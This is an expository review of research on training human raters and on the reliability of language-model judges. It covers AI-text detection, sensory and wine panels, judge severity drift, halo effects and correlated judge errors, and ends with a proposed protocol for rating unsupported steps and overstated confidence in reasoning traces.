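Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, gave people more practice and no explanations. They showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of passages of about 100 words each. Both passages in a pair continued the same text, one written by its human author and the other by GPT-4o. Participants had to say which one a person had written.

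A randomly chosen half of the participants learned after each pair whether they were right and which passage was which. The others saw only their overall result at the end.

| | Immediate feedback | No feedback until the end |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices | 65.1% | 55.4% |
| d-prime, approximately | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Change in the odds of a correct choice with each trial | +5% | No significant change |

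In the feedback group, the odds of a correct choice more than doubled over the session. The other group read just as many passages without feedback and did not improve, so practice alone did not help. Because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random and knew the correct answers, this is good evidence that feedback raised accuracy.

Milička and colleagues also asked participants which passage was easier to read. Participants tended to assume that the more readable passage was the human one, and feedback greatly weakened this tendency but did not eliminate it. Without feedback, the odds of a correct choice were 7.9 times as high when participants had found the human passage easier to read. With feedback, they were 3.4 times as high. This is encouraging for ratings of rigor, since raters of traces also have to learn not to treat pleasant prose as evidence of rigor.

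Feedback also reduced false confidence. The two groups were about equally confident on average, at 4.2 and 4.3 out of 7. But when people without feedback gave the top confidence rating, they were right less than half the time. People with feedback were right much more often when they gave that rating.

The experiment can't show how long the improvement lasts or whether it carries over to other models. All the machine passages came from one version of GPT-4o with its randomness turned off, which may have made its patterns easy to learn. In one passage, a mushroom expert repeatedly says "I love" about mushrooms, their smell, their shape and so on. Participants may have learned to recognize this kind of repetition, which another model might not produce.

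### Experience without a training course

Some people reach far higher accuracy without training from researchers. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid freelancers to read 60 articles, half of them written by GPT-4o. Four people who never used language models, or used them only for tasks other than writing, correctly identified 56.7% of the machine-written articles but mislabeled about 52% of the human-written ones. Five people who often used such models for writing identified 92.7% and mislabeled 3.3%. The d-prime was about 0.1 for the inexperienced readers and 3.3 for the experienced ones.

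The experienced readers got no feedback during the study, but they may have had plenty before it. Someone who asks a chatbot for a draft and then edits it knows the draft came from a chatbot. Over months of such work, a person would see far more labeled examples than the three in the training by Clark and colleagues.

Russell and colleagues compared existing groups of readers rather than testing the effect of training. One of their first five readers, who edited machine text daily, was nearly perfect at detecting it, so they recruited four more people with similar backgrounds. People who choose such work may have been careful readers to begin with.

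Some of the readers also made many errors when they judged four more batches of 60 articles, including some by other models. One reader had caught between 87% and 100% of the machine articles in the first three batches, but caught only 17% of those by a newer model, o1-Pro, and none after the researchers prompted it to sound more human. This reader had relied too much on informal writing as a sign of a human author. Another reader, who looked mainly for words that ChatGPT overuses, mistook 30% of the human articles for machine articles in the batch that included articles by Claude.

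The five readers' majority vote was wrong on only one of the 300 articles, because they relied on different cues and rarely misjudged the same article. If a trainer had taught all five to look for formal language, they might have agreed more closely but all missed the articles by o1-Pro. Training raters to use the same cues can make a panel's combined judgment worse, even if it makes each rater a little better.

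### Teaching a shared standard

Psychologists have studied rater training for decades because managers have to rate their employees. Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, reviewed four approaches and compared their effects on halo, leniency and accuracy. One approach, rater error training, warns people about mistakes such as halo, in which a rater's overall impression influences the scores for separate attributes. But a rater who wants to avoid halo can give different scores to different attributes, which lowers the correlations between the scores without requiring the rater to perceive anything new.

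*Beyond rating accuracy* (2024) recounts that rater error training had inconsistent results, so Bernardin and Buckley proposed frame-of-reference training as an alternative in 1981. This training gives raters a standard for each attribute. A trainer might define "handles complaints well" and show recordings of employees who do it well, passably and badly. The raters practice by scoring more recordings, and the trainer tells them which scores they should have given. The recordings work much like a tasting panel's reference samples.

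Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, combined more than four times as many studies as the 1994 review and concluded that frame-of-reference training makes ratings more accurate. Differential accuracy, which measures how closely a rater's scores on each attribute follow the target scores from one employee to the next, was among the types of accuracy that improved most. This is promising for separating attributes, because a rater with only a general impression of each employee would do badly on this measure whenever employees have different strengths.

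However, the target scores in this research usually come from experts who have studied the recordings closely. "Accuracy" then means agreement with the experts. If the experts all overrate confident employees, the training will teach raters to overrate them too.

Frame-of-reference training also combines several things that could each help: the standards, the practice and the feedback. McCusker and Hauenstein (2017), in *Rater training*, separated them and used a stricter control group than earlier researchers had. They found that:

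- Making repeated practice ratings improved accuracy.
- Feedback on the practice ratings made this improvement larger.
- The training content, which is the part that teaches the standards, improved agreement between raters but did not make them more accurate than the control group.

This is the clearest evidence that agreement and accuracy can respond to different parts of the same course. It also suggests that gains credited to the standards in earlier experiments came from practice. The result partly conflicts with the Czech experiment, where practice without feedback had no effect. People who rate several employees may improve by comparing them and using the scale more consistently, whereas the Czech readers only chose between two passages.

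Training doesn't always help. In *The effect of rater training*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training, then had them rate trainees' suturing and knot-tying with four assessment tools. The training had no significant effect. Surgeons may already share a standard for a good knot, which would leave little to teach. The experiment was also small, with only about a 40% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between the groups.

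### A workshop on twenty attributes

Developers who collect ratings of model outputs often train raters by having them label some items, discuss their disagreements and try again. In *Towards Understanding and Measuring Cognitive Atrophy in LLM Behaviour*, Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026) measured the results of a workshop that used this method. They were studying whether chatbots that offer mental health support take over users' coping and decisions. Three clinical experts defined 20 attributes, such as whether a response tries to fix the user's problem instead of exploring it.

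Seven graduate students in clinical programs then scored one set of user messages and chatbot responses, attended a workshop about their disagreements, and scored another set. Each set required about 400 scores from each student. The researchers compared the scores with a consensus of the three experts:

| Reviewer | Match with the experts before | Match with the experts after | Change in percentage points |
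|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.2% | 82.8% | +1.6 |
| 2 | 76.6% | 80.2% | +3.6 |
| 3 | 72.7% | 78.7% | +6.0 |
| 4 | 75.6% | 76.4% | +0.8 |
| 5 | 70.8% | 78.6% | +7.8 |
| 6 | 68.3% | 76.1% | +7.8 |
| 7 | 69.9% | 69.0% | −0.9 |

Badawi and colleagues dropped reviewer 7 and report an average gain of 4.6 points for the other six. With reviewer 7 included, the average gain is 3.8. Removing someone who matches the experts poorly is a sensible way to build a panel, but it exaggerates the workshop's effect.

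Even 3.8 points may overstate the effect. There was no group without a workshop, so the gain may partly reflect an easier second set or the reviewers' practice. Two of the reviewers who had started lowest improved the most, but some of that would be expected by chance, because an unusually bad score tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

The researchers report gains by reviewer, not by attribute, so it isn't clear which distinctions the workshop taught. They do break down agreement in the second round by type of attribute. The six remaining reviewers matched the experts on 87.3% of scores for the user's message, such as how emotional it was, and on 77.9% of scores for the chatbot's response. They matched on 73.3% of yes-or-no warnings about the response, such as whether it validated something harmful.

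Badawi and colleagues attribute the low figure for warnings to rare events. But rare events lower kappa, not the raw percentage, as in the case of the two examiners and the 60 dogs. Agreement of 73.3% on yes-or-no questions more likely means that the reviewers and the experts had different thresholds for answering yes.

The researchers also measured agreement leniently for six attributes, treating two neighboring points on the scale as the same score. In the second round, pairs of reviewers agreed on 75.6% of scores with this rule and 69.3% without it.

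The main difficulty is interpreting the gains, because the experts who supplied the answers had also written the definitions. A rater who moves toward the experts' answers has become more accurate if "exploring the problem" means whatever the experts say it means. But if the score is supposed to show whether a response helps people think for themselves, the experts could be wrong, and only evidence about users could show that. Similarly, a rater can learn to apply a developer's definition of rigor without getting better at finding unsound arguments.

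### Does feedback change what raters perceive?

These experiments suggest a hypothesis: feedback about the truth improves perception, while discussion only makes raters conform. The evidence supports some of this.

The Czech experiment shows that feedback can raise accuracy, but it is less certain whether feedback changes what readers perceive. Several of the Czech readers without feedback were wrong on most pairs, which Milička and colleagues attribute to mistaken strategies. These readers could probably tell the passages apart but had the labels reversed. A reader who is wrong 70% of the time for this reason would need only one or two corrections to be right 70% of the time, without noticing anything new in the passages.

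Research on tasters suggests the same. *Effect of product knowledge on profiling performance comparing various sensory laboratories* (2007) compared panels with different backgrounds and found that assessors who knew the product from quality control told samples apart better than those with general experience describing many foods. The study attributes sensory learning more to words and attention than to sharper senses.

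This would also explain why expertise is often narrow. According to a review, *How we learn to like*, experts could detect a lemon smell added to clove at concentrations too low for other people to notice. They were also better at naming lemon, orange, cinnamon and lilac, but were no better across the full range of household smells. Similarly, a rater trained to find skipped cases in number theory may be no better than an untrained rater at finding a bad causal claim in a medical answer.

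Whether a rater has learned to perceive a feature or only to use it correctly matters to a developer when the outputs change, though it may not matter before then if the ratings are right. For example, a rater who has learned that repetition is a sign of machine-written text has to learn again when a new model stops repeating itself.

Raters can learn about as quickly from a discussion after the session as from immediate feedback. In *Feedback calibration*, Findlay, Castura and Lesschaeve (2007) gave 16 new wine tasters ten two-hour lessons together, then randomly split them into two panels. For three weeks, both panels scored the same 20 red wines. One panel saw a graph of its performance in the booth right after scoring, and the other had a conventional debriefing at the end of each session. Both moved toward the target scores at a similar rate.

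Both panels received some kind of feedback, so this experiment compares two ways of giving it and can't show what happens without any. With eight people in each panel, it could also have missed a moderate difference. The targets came from another, more experienced panel, so, as with the graduate students, moving closer to them is evidence of agreement with better-trained people.

The claim that discussion produces only conformity has weaker support. McCusker and Hauenstein found that teaching standards raised only agreement, but learning a standard differs from discussing disagreements. Badawi and colleagues tested discussion, but they had no outside fact to compare the scores with. They also report agreement between reviewers only for the second round, so it is impossible to tell whether the reviewers moved toward the experts more than toward each other.

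Discussion should also help more with judging reasoning than with judging taste. A taster who notices a faint burnt note that nine others miss can't prove it to them, but a rater who notices the false rule in the trace about 97 can point out that 91 is 7 times 13, which the others can check. Discussion should therefore raise accuracy when a fault is easy to demonstrate. Discussing vague complaints, such as that an argument "feels thin", is riskier because the most confident or senior person may decide the outcome.

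A direct test would compare three groups of raters. One would get feedback about faults planted in reasoning traces, another would discuss the same traces without learning the answers, and the third would only practice. All three would then judge new traces. If the hypothesis is right, raters in the discussion group would agree with each other more than those in the practice group but find no more of the faults.

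### What training leaves in place

Even experienced judges can be inconsistent when they rate the same thing more than once. In *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, Hodgson (2008) tested 65 to 70 expert judges a year for four years. Each panel of four judges received a set of 30 wines that included three glasses poured from the same bottle. Only about 10% of judges gave all three glasses ratings in the same medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine ratings ranging from bronze to gold. Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked.

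In a later paper, *How Expert are "Expert" Wine Judges?*, Hodgson (2009) proposed that judges should count as experts only if their repeated scores agree with a weighted kappa of at least 0.7. Fewer than 30% of the judges in that competition and in another study reached this level.

These judges were awarding medals for overall quality, which is harder to score consistently than one defined attribute. They also normally can't find out that they gave the same wine two different scores. The results therefore show that even very experienced judges need to be checked for consistency, but leave open whether judges can learn to be consistent.

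Other limits seem to come from the senses themselves. Livermore and Laing (1996), in *Influence of training and experience on the perception of multicomponent odor mixtures*, tested a trained panel of ten women and an expert panel of eight male perfumers and flavorists. Both panels smelled seven common odors, quite different from each other and equally strong, alone or in mixtures of up to five. Both could pick out only three or four odors in a complex mixture, and training did not raise this number.

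*Psychophysical Analysis of Complex Odor Mixtures* (Laing and Jinks, 2001) reviews similar results for day visitors to a research institute, people with three weeks of daily practice, and professionals. None of these groups often identified more than three odors in a mixture. Laing and Jinks explain that odors compete for the same receptors in the nose, and that strong signals suppress weaker ones on the way to the brain. Much of the information is therefore lost before a person can pay attention to it. In a mixture of about a dozen equally strong odors, people can't identify any.

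The same difficulty arises when mixtures include tastes as well as odors. In *The capacity of humans to identify components in complex odor-taste mixtures*, Marshall, Laing and colleagues trained 43 people to recognize three odors and three tastes. The participants could identify most of the components in mixtures of two, but had great difficulty with more complex mixtures.

Training may still help below the limit. *Perceptual Blending in Odor Mixtures* compared 32 people trained on odors with 20 untrained people, using mixtures of two or three odors. The trained group appeared better at perceiving the separate components instead of a single blended smell. But as with the frequent users of ChatGPT, these were existing groups that may have differed in other ways.

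Raters may be able to judge more than three or four attributes of a reasoning trace, because they can reread a false sentence, whereas a person can't go back to a smell that their nose has suppressed. Limits on judging text are more likely to come from knowledge, time and attention. A rater who doesn't know that a theorem requires a continuous function won't notice that the model applied it to a discontinuous one, however much they have practiced with the rating scale.

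Some rating errors come from the scoresheet, and training doesn't reliably remove them. Clark and Lawless (1994), in *Limiting response alternatives in time-intensity scaling*, had panelists repeatedly rate a sweetened drink over 90 seconds, with and without an aromatic flavor. The panelists rated the flavored drink as sweeter, but the difference was smaller when they could also rate flavor.

When people notice a quality but have no scale for it, they tend to include it in their ratings on the scales they do have, which sensory scientists call "halo dumping". The panelists did this even if they had used both the sweetness and flavor scales in an earlier session, so knowing that the two attributes are separate didn't prevent it unless they also had both scales in front of them.

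If raters dump in the same way when they judge text, a developer who asks only for a rigor score will get a score that partly reflects clear writing, even from raters who understand the difference. A separate clarity scale might reduce this, but extra scales can also cause errors. In one of Clark and Lawless's experiments, panelists rated sugar with no added flavor as less sweet when the scoresheet included a flavor scale. They may have felt that they had to divide their points between the two scales.

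## Language models as raters

A researcher can't easily ask twelve people to score the same 2,377 essays three times each. They would get tired and remember some essays from the previous round. Model judges have neither problem, because each request normally starts afresh. Sunkavalli ran nearly this experiment with twelve model judges, plus several extra tests, for about $460.

In most studies with human raters, each rater scores only some of the items, so a low average could mean that the rater is strict or that the items were weak. If every rater scores every item, comparing their averages shows which raters are stricter.

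Researchers can also change one detail of the instructions and rerun the whole test. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of a rubric's levels, then converted the scores back. Judges' scores changed more than when the same judge simply repeated the task, so the numbers themselves influenced the scores, as the wording of the instructions did for the compositional collapse category.

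### Separating the judge from the text

The many-facet Rasch model puts items, raters and attributes on one scale. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, write it as

log[P(c + 1) / P(c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ_c

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that a rater gives an item the score c + 1 rather than c. On the right, θ is the quality of the item, ρ is the severity of the rater, δ is how hard it is to score well on the attribute, and τ_c is the threshold for the step from c to c + 1.

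Suppose two judges score the rigor of a trace from 1 to 3. The trace has a quality of 1, rigor has a difficulty of 0.5, and the thresholds are −1 for the step from 1 to 2 and +1 for the step from 2 to 3:

| | Lenient judge | Severe judge |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Log-odds of a 2 rather than a 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Log-odds of a 3 rather than a 2 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| Chance of a 1 | 6% | 33% |
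| Chance of a 2 | 47% | 55% |
| Chance of a 3 | 47% | 12% |
| Average score | 2.4 | 1.8 |

The severe judge would give a trace with a quality of 2.5 an average score of 2.4, the same average that the lenient judge gives this trace. An analyst who has estimated the judges' severity can therefore compare traces that different judges scored.

A judge's severity varies across items and attributes, but the model assumes it is constant. The residuals (the differences between actual and predicted scores) are therefore also informative.

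### Twelve judges and 2,377 essays

Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the data. The study used 977 practice essays in Portuguese for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which markers score from 0 to 1,000, and 1,400 essays in English, each with scores from two trained raters.

On the Portuguese essays, the most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 30 points above the human markers on average, and the most severe, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 189 points below them. Despite this 219-point spread, every judge's scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both correlated at 0.53, although their averages were 149 points apart, so a developer comparing them by correlation alone would miss the difference in severity.

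Trained people differ much less in severity than the model judges do. On the English essays, the two human raters' averages differed by at most about 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it. Eleven judges will naturally have a wider range than two people, but the standard deviation across judges was also 8 to 15 times what the two humans' scores imply.

Severity matters most when a score has a fixed meaning, such as a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed with the human markers but failed with the judge Nova Lite. Sunkavalli used 100 essays with human scores to correct Nova Lite's average, which reduced the figure to 10%. However, Nova Lite then passed another 16% that the markers had failed.

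Applying the same correction to every score can't fully fix the problem, because some judges' severity depended on the quality of the essay. Relative to people's scores, judges were harsher on strong essays than on weak ones in two of the four sets of English essays. In another set they weren't, and in the last the pattern reversed.

Repeating the request didn't help much either. Nine of the twelve judges met Sunkavalli's standard for repeatability after one call, and the other three needed two. But on three of the four English sets, even the best judge was further from the human scores than the two trained raters were from each other. Averaging more calls brings the score closer to the judge's own average, which may be wrong.

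*Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a similar problem for judges that choose between two answers. Across 21 models and 541,000 judgments, highly repeatable judges often had a severe position bias, meaning their choice depended on which answer came first. None of the 21 models showed more than a very slight preference for longer answers, which was the best-known bias of model judges in 2023, so that bias may now be minor, at least on those benchmarks.

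### When a provider updates the model

Sunkavalli's judges included five pairs in which one model was a later version of the other or its provider's next generation. Severity changed in all five:

| Change of version | Change in average score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
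| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The two Sonnet updates moved scores in opposite directions, so nobody could have predicted the second from the first. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years would see scores drop by 133 points even if the students wrote equally well. A developer who changed judges while training a model could mistake a more lenient judge for better reasoning.

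In four of the five cases, the update changed agreement with human scores as well as severity, contrary to Sunkavalli's prediction that agreement would stay the same and make the shift in severity hard to notice. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions was usually enough to detect four of the shifts, but detecting the 19-point shift took about 100.

All the models ran on one company's platform, so part of a shift could come from the platform's software. Hosted models can also become unavailable. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study, and the model never scored the English essays.

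### Residual halo

The Rasch model can be used to look for halo. Under the model, a judge who scores an essay's grammar higher than predicted is no more likely to score its argument higher than predicted. If the residuals, the differences between actual and predicted scores, are positively correlated across attributes, their average correlation is called residual halo.

The judges' residual halo averaged 0.26 on the Portuguese essays. For trained human raters, the figure was between 0.00 and 0.07 on one set of English essays and 0.26 on another. Judges therefore seemed to show at least as much halo as people, but the comparison mixed two languages and two lists of attributes.

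Sunkavalli then had the judges score the same attributes of the same English essays as the human raters, and fitted one model to everyone's scores on each set:

| Essays | Judges (median) | The two trained raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

In the matched comparison, people showed more halo than most of the judges. Their halo figures had risen sharply even though their scores were unchanged. This is probably because there were eleven judges and only two people, so the statistical model's estimate of an essay's quality mostly reflected the judges' opinion. If a human rater liked an essay more than the judges did, all of that rater's scores for it would be higher than predicted, and the residuals would correlate. The matched comparison may therefore exaggerate human halo. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved, which seems right.

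Scoring each attribute in a separate call can reduce halo in model judges. When Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper judges do this, their median residual halo on the same essays fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and it fell for five of the six. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate calls in its main tests for the same reason. But a judge can still react to the same pleasant prose in every call, as separate human raters can.

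### Where people and models differ

Sachdeva and Boudol applied the Rasch model to language models' ratings of hate speech, fixing the comments and survey items at the values estimated from human ratings. All nine language models rated comments as hateful more readily than the median person did. Across a larger group of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to do so less readily (a correlation of 0.52).

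Each judge's overall severity figure hid some large differences between questions. Models applied the overall label "hate speech" more readily than their general severity would predict, but they were less ready to say that a comment dehumanized people or called for violence. Their disagreements with people suggested that the models read these specific items more literally. If models judge reasoning the same way, they might readily call a trace weak but rarely mark the particular fault.

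Reversing the question order also changed the severity of four of the nine models, those with the lowest scores on a general capability index. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the less hateful of two neighboring responses rose by 84%. Question order can affect people too, but this is hard to test by asking one person the questions in both orders, because their answers to one version can affect their answers to the other.

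Cong and colleagues compared how eight people and 17 fairly small language models scored 1,600 news summaries for coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance. They fitted a separate Rasch model to each group's scores, and called a case hard for a group if the gap between its scores and the Rasch model's predictions was above the group's median.

| Attribute | Cases hard for people | Cases hard for models |
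|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 50.8% | 74.7% |
| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |

The two groups agreed moderately on which summaries were good (correlation 0.37) but hardly at all on which cases were hard (0.15). When the researchers kept only the three human experts and the seven largest models, the rank correlation rose to 0.69 for quality but was only 0.09 for hardness.

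Consistency requires checking each claim against the article, which small models may do erratically. The low figure for coherence is harder to interpret because it could mean that the models judge coherence well, or that they share a tendency, such as giving high scores to any smooth paragraph, that makes their scores predictable.

### From essays to reasoning traces

The essay audit's method applies to reasoning traces with little change, but its numerical results do not. Sunkavalli found that a judge's severity differed by up to 0.84 human standard deviations between the Portuguese and English essays, so a correction based on essays would probably be wrong for traces. Essays also have no correct answer, whereas a judge of a math trace may have one and may rely on it instead of assessing the reasoning.

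Scores for different qualities of traces seem to correlate with each other at least as strongly as those for essays. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to score traces on four attributes. Scores for faithfulness (internal consistency without hidden shortcuts), coherence and usefulness of the steps correlated with each other at 0.90 to 0.98, but factuality correlated with them at only 0.35 to 0.61. The judge in *Brittlebench* (2026) gave each trace several scores, which all correlated at 0.9 or more, so the researchers used only the overall score.

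These are ordinary correlations rather than measures of residual halo, so they could partly reflect real links between the qualities. But a correlation of 0.9 or more means the judges rarely scored the qualities very differently, as they should for a trace that reads well but contains a wrong calculation. Both judges also had the correct answer, so an obvious next test would be to withhold it and have them rate each quality in a separate call.

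Deliberately planted faults are more informative. *C2-Faith* (2026) took verified chains of reasoning and either replaced a step with one that didn't follow or deleted steps. Model judges found it much harder to locate a bad step than to detect that there was one, and they consistently overestimated how complete the shortened chains were. People also had trouble with missing steps, which were the hardest errors to notice in the experiment by Park and colleagues.

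Language-model judges can agree with human experts on average scores but disagree with them on single traces. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), two people with chemistry expertise scored 60 traces. On how well each model predicted experimental results, the judges' average scores per model correlated with the experts' at 0.86 and 0.92. That is useful for ranking models, but deciding whether to trust a particular trace requires agreement on single traces.

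### Eighty-seven attributes

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested many more attributes in *JudgeProfile*. They gave 21 judges 50,013 pairs of responses and asked which response in each pair had more of each of 87 attributes, such as humor, rigor or verbosity. They asked about each attribute in a separate call and repeated each comparison with the responses in the opposite order, making 182.7 million calls in total. They counted a judgment only if the judge chose the same response both times.

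Judges often agreed about attributes even when they preferred different responses. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which of two home workout plans was better, but all 19 found the same one more specific. Across the whole collection, when two of these 19 judges preferred different responses, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute judgments that both had made consistently.

Of the 87 attributes, 20 were at or above the median both for how often judges saw a difference and for how consistently they named the same response. These included rigor, justification quality and completeness of reasoning, but not clarity, logical validity or calibration. Honesty was not among the 87 attributes.

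| Attribute | Comparisons that both judges resolved | Agreement on these | Agreement when the judges preferred different responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 56% | 97% | 96% |
| Justification quality | 43% | 94% | 90% |
| Rigor | 42% | 92% | 84% |
| Clarity | 41% | 85% | 72% |
| Logical validity | 25% | 89% | 68% |
| Factual accuracy | 25% | 85% | 64% |
| Calibration | 22% | 87% | 63% |

If judges took rigor to mean that each step supports the next, they should have rated it about as consistently as logical validity. They rated it more consistently, which suggests that they took it to mean something closer to thoroughness. Many of the other consistently judged attributes, such as breadth, depth and level of detail, describe how much a response contains. A judge could compare the "rigor" of two responses consistently by noticing which one is more detailed. The low figures for logical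 validity don't prove that judges can't perceive it, since many pairs may not have differed in validity.

The high agreement also depends on leaving out unstable judgments. When Cao and colleagues used only the first reading of each pair, agreement was 76.5% on attributes and 76.7% on overall preference. Without the unstable judgments, it was 90.7% on attributes and 77.1% on overall preference, but two judges both gave a stable answer in only about 30% of comparisons. When "no clear difference" counted as a separate answer, kappa was lower for attributes (0.43) than for overall preference (0.49). Judges thus mostly agree on which response has more of an attribute when both see a stable difference, but they often disagree about whether there is one.

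The researchers also tested seven people on 23 pairs, with two or three attributes for each. People agreed on 92.3% of attribute judgments and 62.1% of overall preferences. This resembles the result for models, but the researchers had picked pairs whose differences were easy to inspect, so it is weak evidence of how much people agree on ordinary pairs.

### Writing better instructions from human scores

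Human raters usually give a score without explaining it. In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct the raters' reasons. They had a reasoning model rate each item 16 times and kept the first reasoning trace that ended in the same score as the human rating. Another model then used these traces to write a more detailed codebook, with steps to follow and fuller descriptions of each score. Nobody knows whether the human raters reasoned the same way.

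Four leading models then scored stories, essays, summaries, translations and chatbot responses with the old and new codebooks. With the better of two new versions, the models' average rank correlation with human scores (Kendall's tau) rose from 0.32 to 0.36. Agreement among the models (intraclass correlation) rose from 0.58 to 0.62.

The exception was how engaging a story is, where agreement among the models fell from 0.88 to 0.81 while their correlation with human scores rose from 0.30 to 0.38. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the old codebook had given the models a shared bias. Someone who compared the codebooks only by agreement among models would have kept the old one, even though it matched human scores less well.

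The traces also helped when the researchers trained smaller models as judges, raising the average correlation with human scores from 0.20 to 0.28. Training on scores alone left it almost unchanged at 0.19. Engagement was again the exception, as its correlation fell from 0.28 to 0.05 after training with traces.

### Whether several models make a panel

Developers often use several judges and take a majority vote, assuming that models from different companies make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this assumption with nine models from seven families. The judges had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority choice of 100 people counted as the right answer.

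If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of r, they hold about as much independent information as

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

judges whose errors are unrelated. The nine judges' errors correlated at 0.39, so their effective number was 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2. However many similar judges a developer adds, it can't exceed 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more similar.

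Kohli estimates that ten human labels are equivalent to four to six independent ones. This comparison favors people, because the majority's answer was treated as correct, so mistakes that most people made were not counted. But the models did no better on preference questions with fixed answers, where nine judges were equivalent to 2.0 independent ones.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared stronger and weaker judges on 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a test with known answers:

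| Judges | Average accuracy | Correlation of errors | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models, including those three | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| The six leading and five small models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Using leading models from different companies didn't help, because they shared about as many errors as three versions of Gemini did. Adding the small models doubled the effective number of judges, but the three strongest judges alone were still more accurate, since a judge with unusual errors helps only if it is right often enough. On a second test, of response safety, the mixed group did best, scoring 71.3% against 68.0% for the three strongest.

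Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong on 3 pairs in 100, and each judge is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the judges would appear to be about 92% accurate. Their apparent errors would correlate at 0.33, because they would usually all be marked wrong on those three pairs. This could explain part, but probably not all, of the 0.56 correlation for the strongest judges.

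A developer can't treat each judge's vote as separate evidence. If ten judges compare two systems on the same 100 pairs, they produce 1,000 votes, but the sample size is still 100. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly sampled one part of RewardBench and found a significant difference 79% of the time when they counted votes and 52% when they counted pairs.

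## A training and rating protocol for reasoning quality

No published study appears to have used a full sensory panel protocol, from screening to reports on each rater, with raters of model reasoning. Anyone building such a panel has to combine parts that researchers have tested separately, mostly on other material. One possible design covers unsupported steps, which are a narrow part of rigor, and overstated confidence, which is a narrow part of honesty.

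Some people who label data already know the tasting analogy. Label Studio's *The Sweet Science of Subjective Evaluation* describes a 2026 conference where attendees tasted two pieces of chocolate and picked flavor notes, to show how a task that seems easy goes wrong when raters have little or no training.

*A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest thing to a panel for AI output, which rated speech. Three people scored 209 recordings of a customer service agent on eight attributes from 1 to 5, with written descriptions for scores 1, 3 and 5. They first scored the same five recordings alone, then met to discuss their disagreements. The researchers had planted defects, such as noise or dead air, in 57 of the recordings.

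This preparation did not produce a reliable panel. On the 152 natural recordings, the average rank correlation between two raters was at most 0.27 for any attribute. Five of the eight attributes averaged above 4, so the recordings may have differed little on those. Sayyad and colleagues recommend leaving two attributes out of headline results until someone rewrites their definitions. The raters had no screening test and no practice on recordings with known defects, which a tasting panel would have used to check their perception.

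### Keeping the two attributes apart

A model that skips a step and then states its answer firmly seems guilty of both faults, so the lexicon needs rules that separate them:

- Unsupported step: a step that does not follow from the problem, the earlier steps or a fact the rater can look up. Raters assume that the earlier steps are true, so that one fault doesn't count again in every step that builds on it. A gap doesn't count if an ordinary reader in the subject could fill it in one line.
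- Overstated confidence: the final answer claims more certainty, or more checking, than the trace supports. Raters take the steps of the trace at face value, even if some are wrong.

This invented trace has neither fault:

> 97 is odd, so 2 does not divide it. Its digits add up to 16, which is not a multiple of 3, so 3 does not divide it. It does not end in 0 or 5, so 5 does not divide it. Of the 12 numbers between 50 and 100 that pass these tests, 10 are prime.
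>
> Answer: 97 is probably prime.

To plant an unsupported step, an editor can replace "Its digits add up to 16" with "It ends in 7". It is still true that 3 doesn't divide 97, but the last digit can't show this, since 27 also ends in 7. To plant overstated confidence, the editor deletes "probably" from the answer. Together, the two edits give four versions:

| | "97 is probably prime" | "97 is prime" |
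|---|---|---|
| "Its digits add up to 16" | Neither fault | Overstated confidence |
| "It ends in 7" | Unsupported step | Both faults |

If raters judge the attributes separately, their marks for unsupported steps should change only from row to row of the table, and their confidence scores only from column to column.

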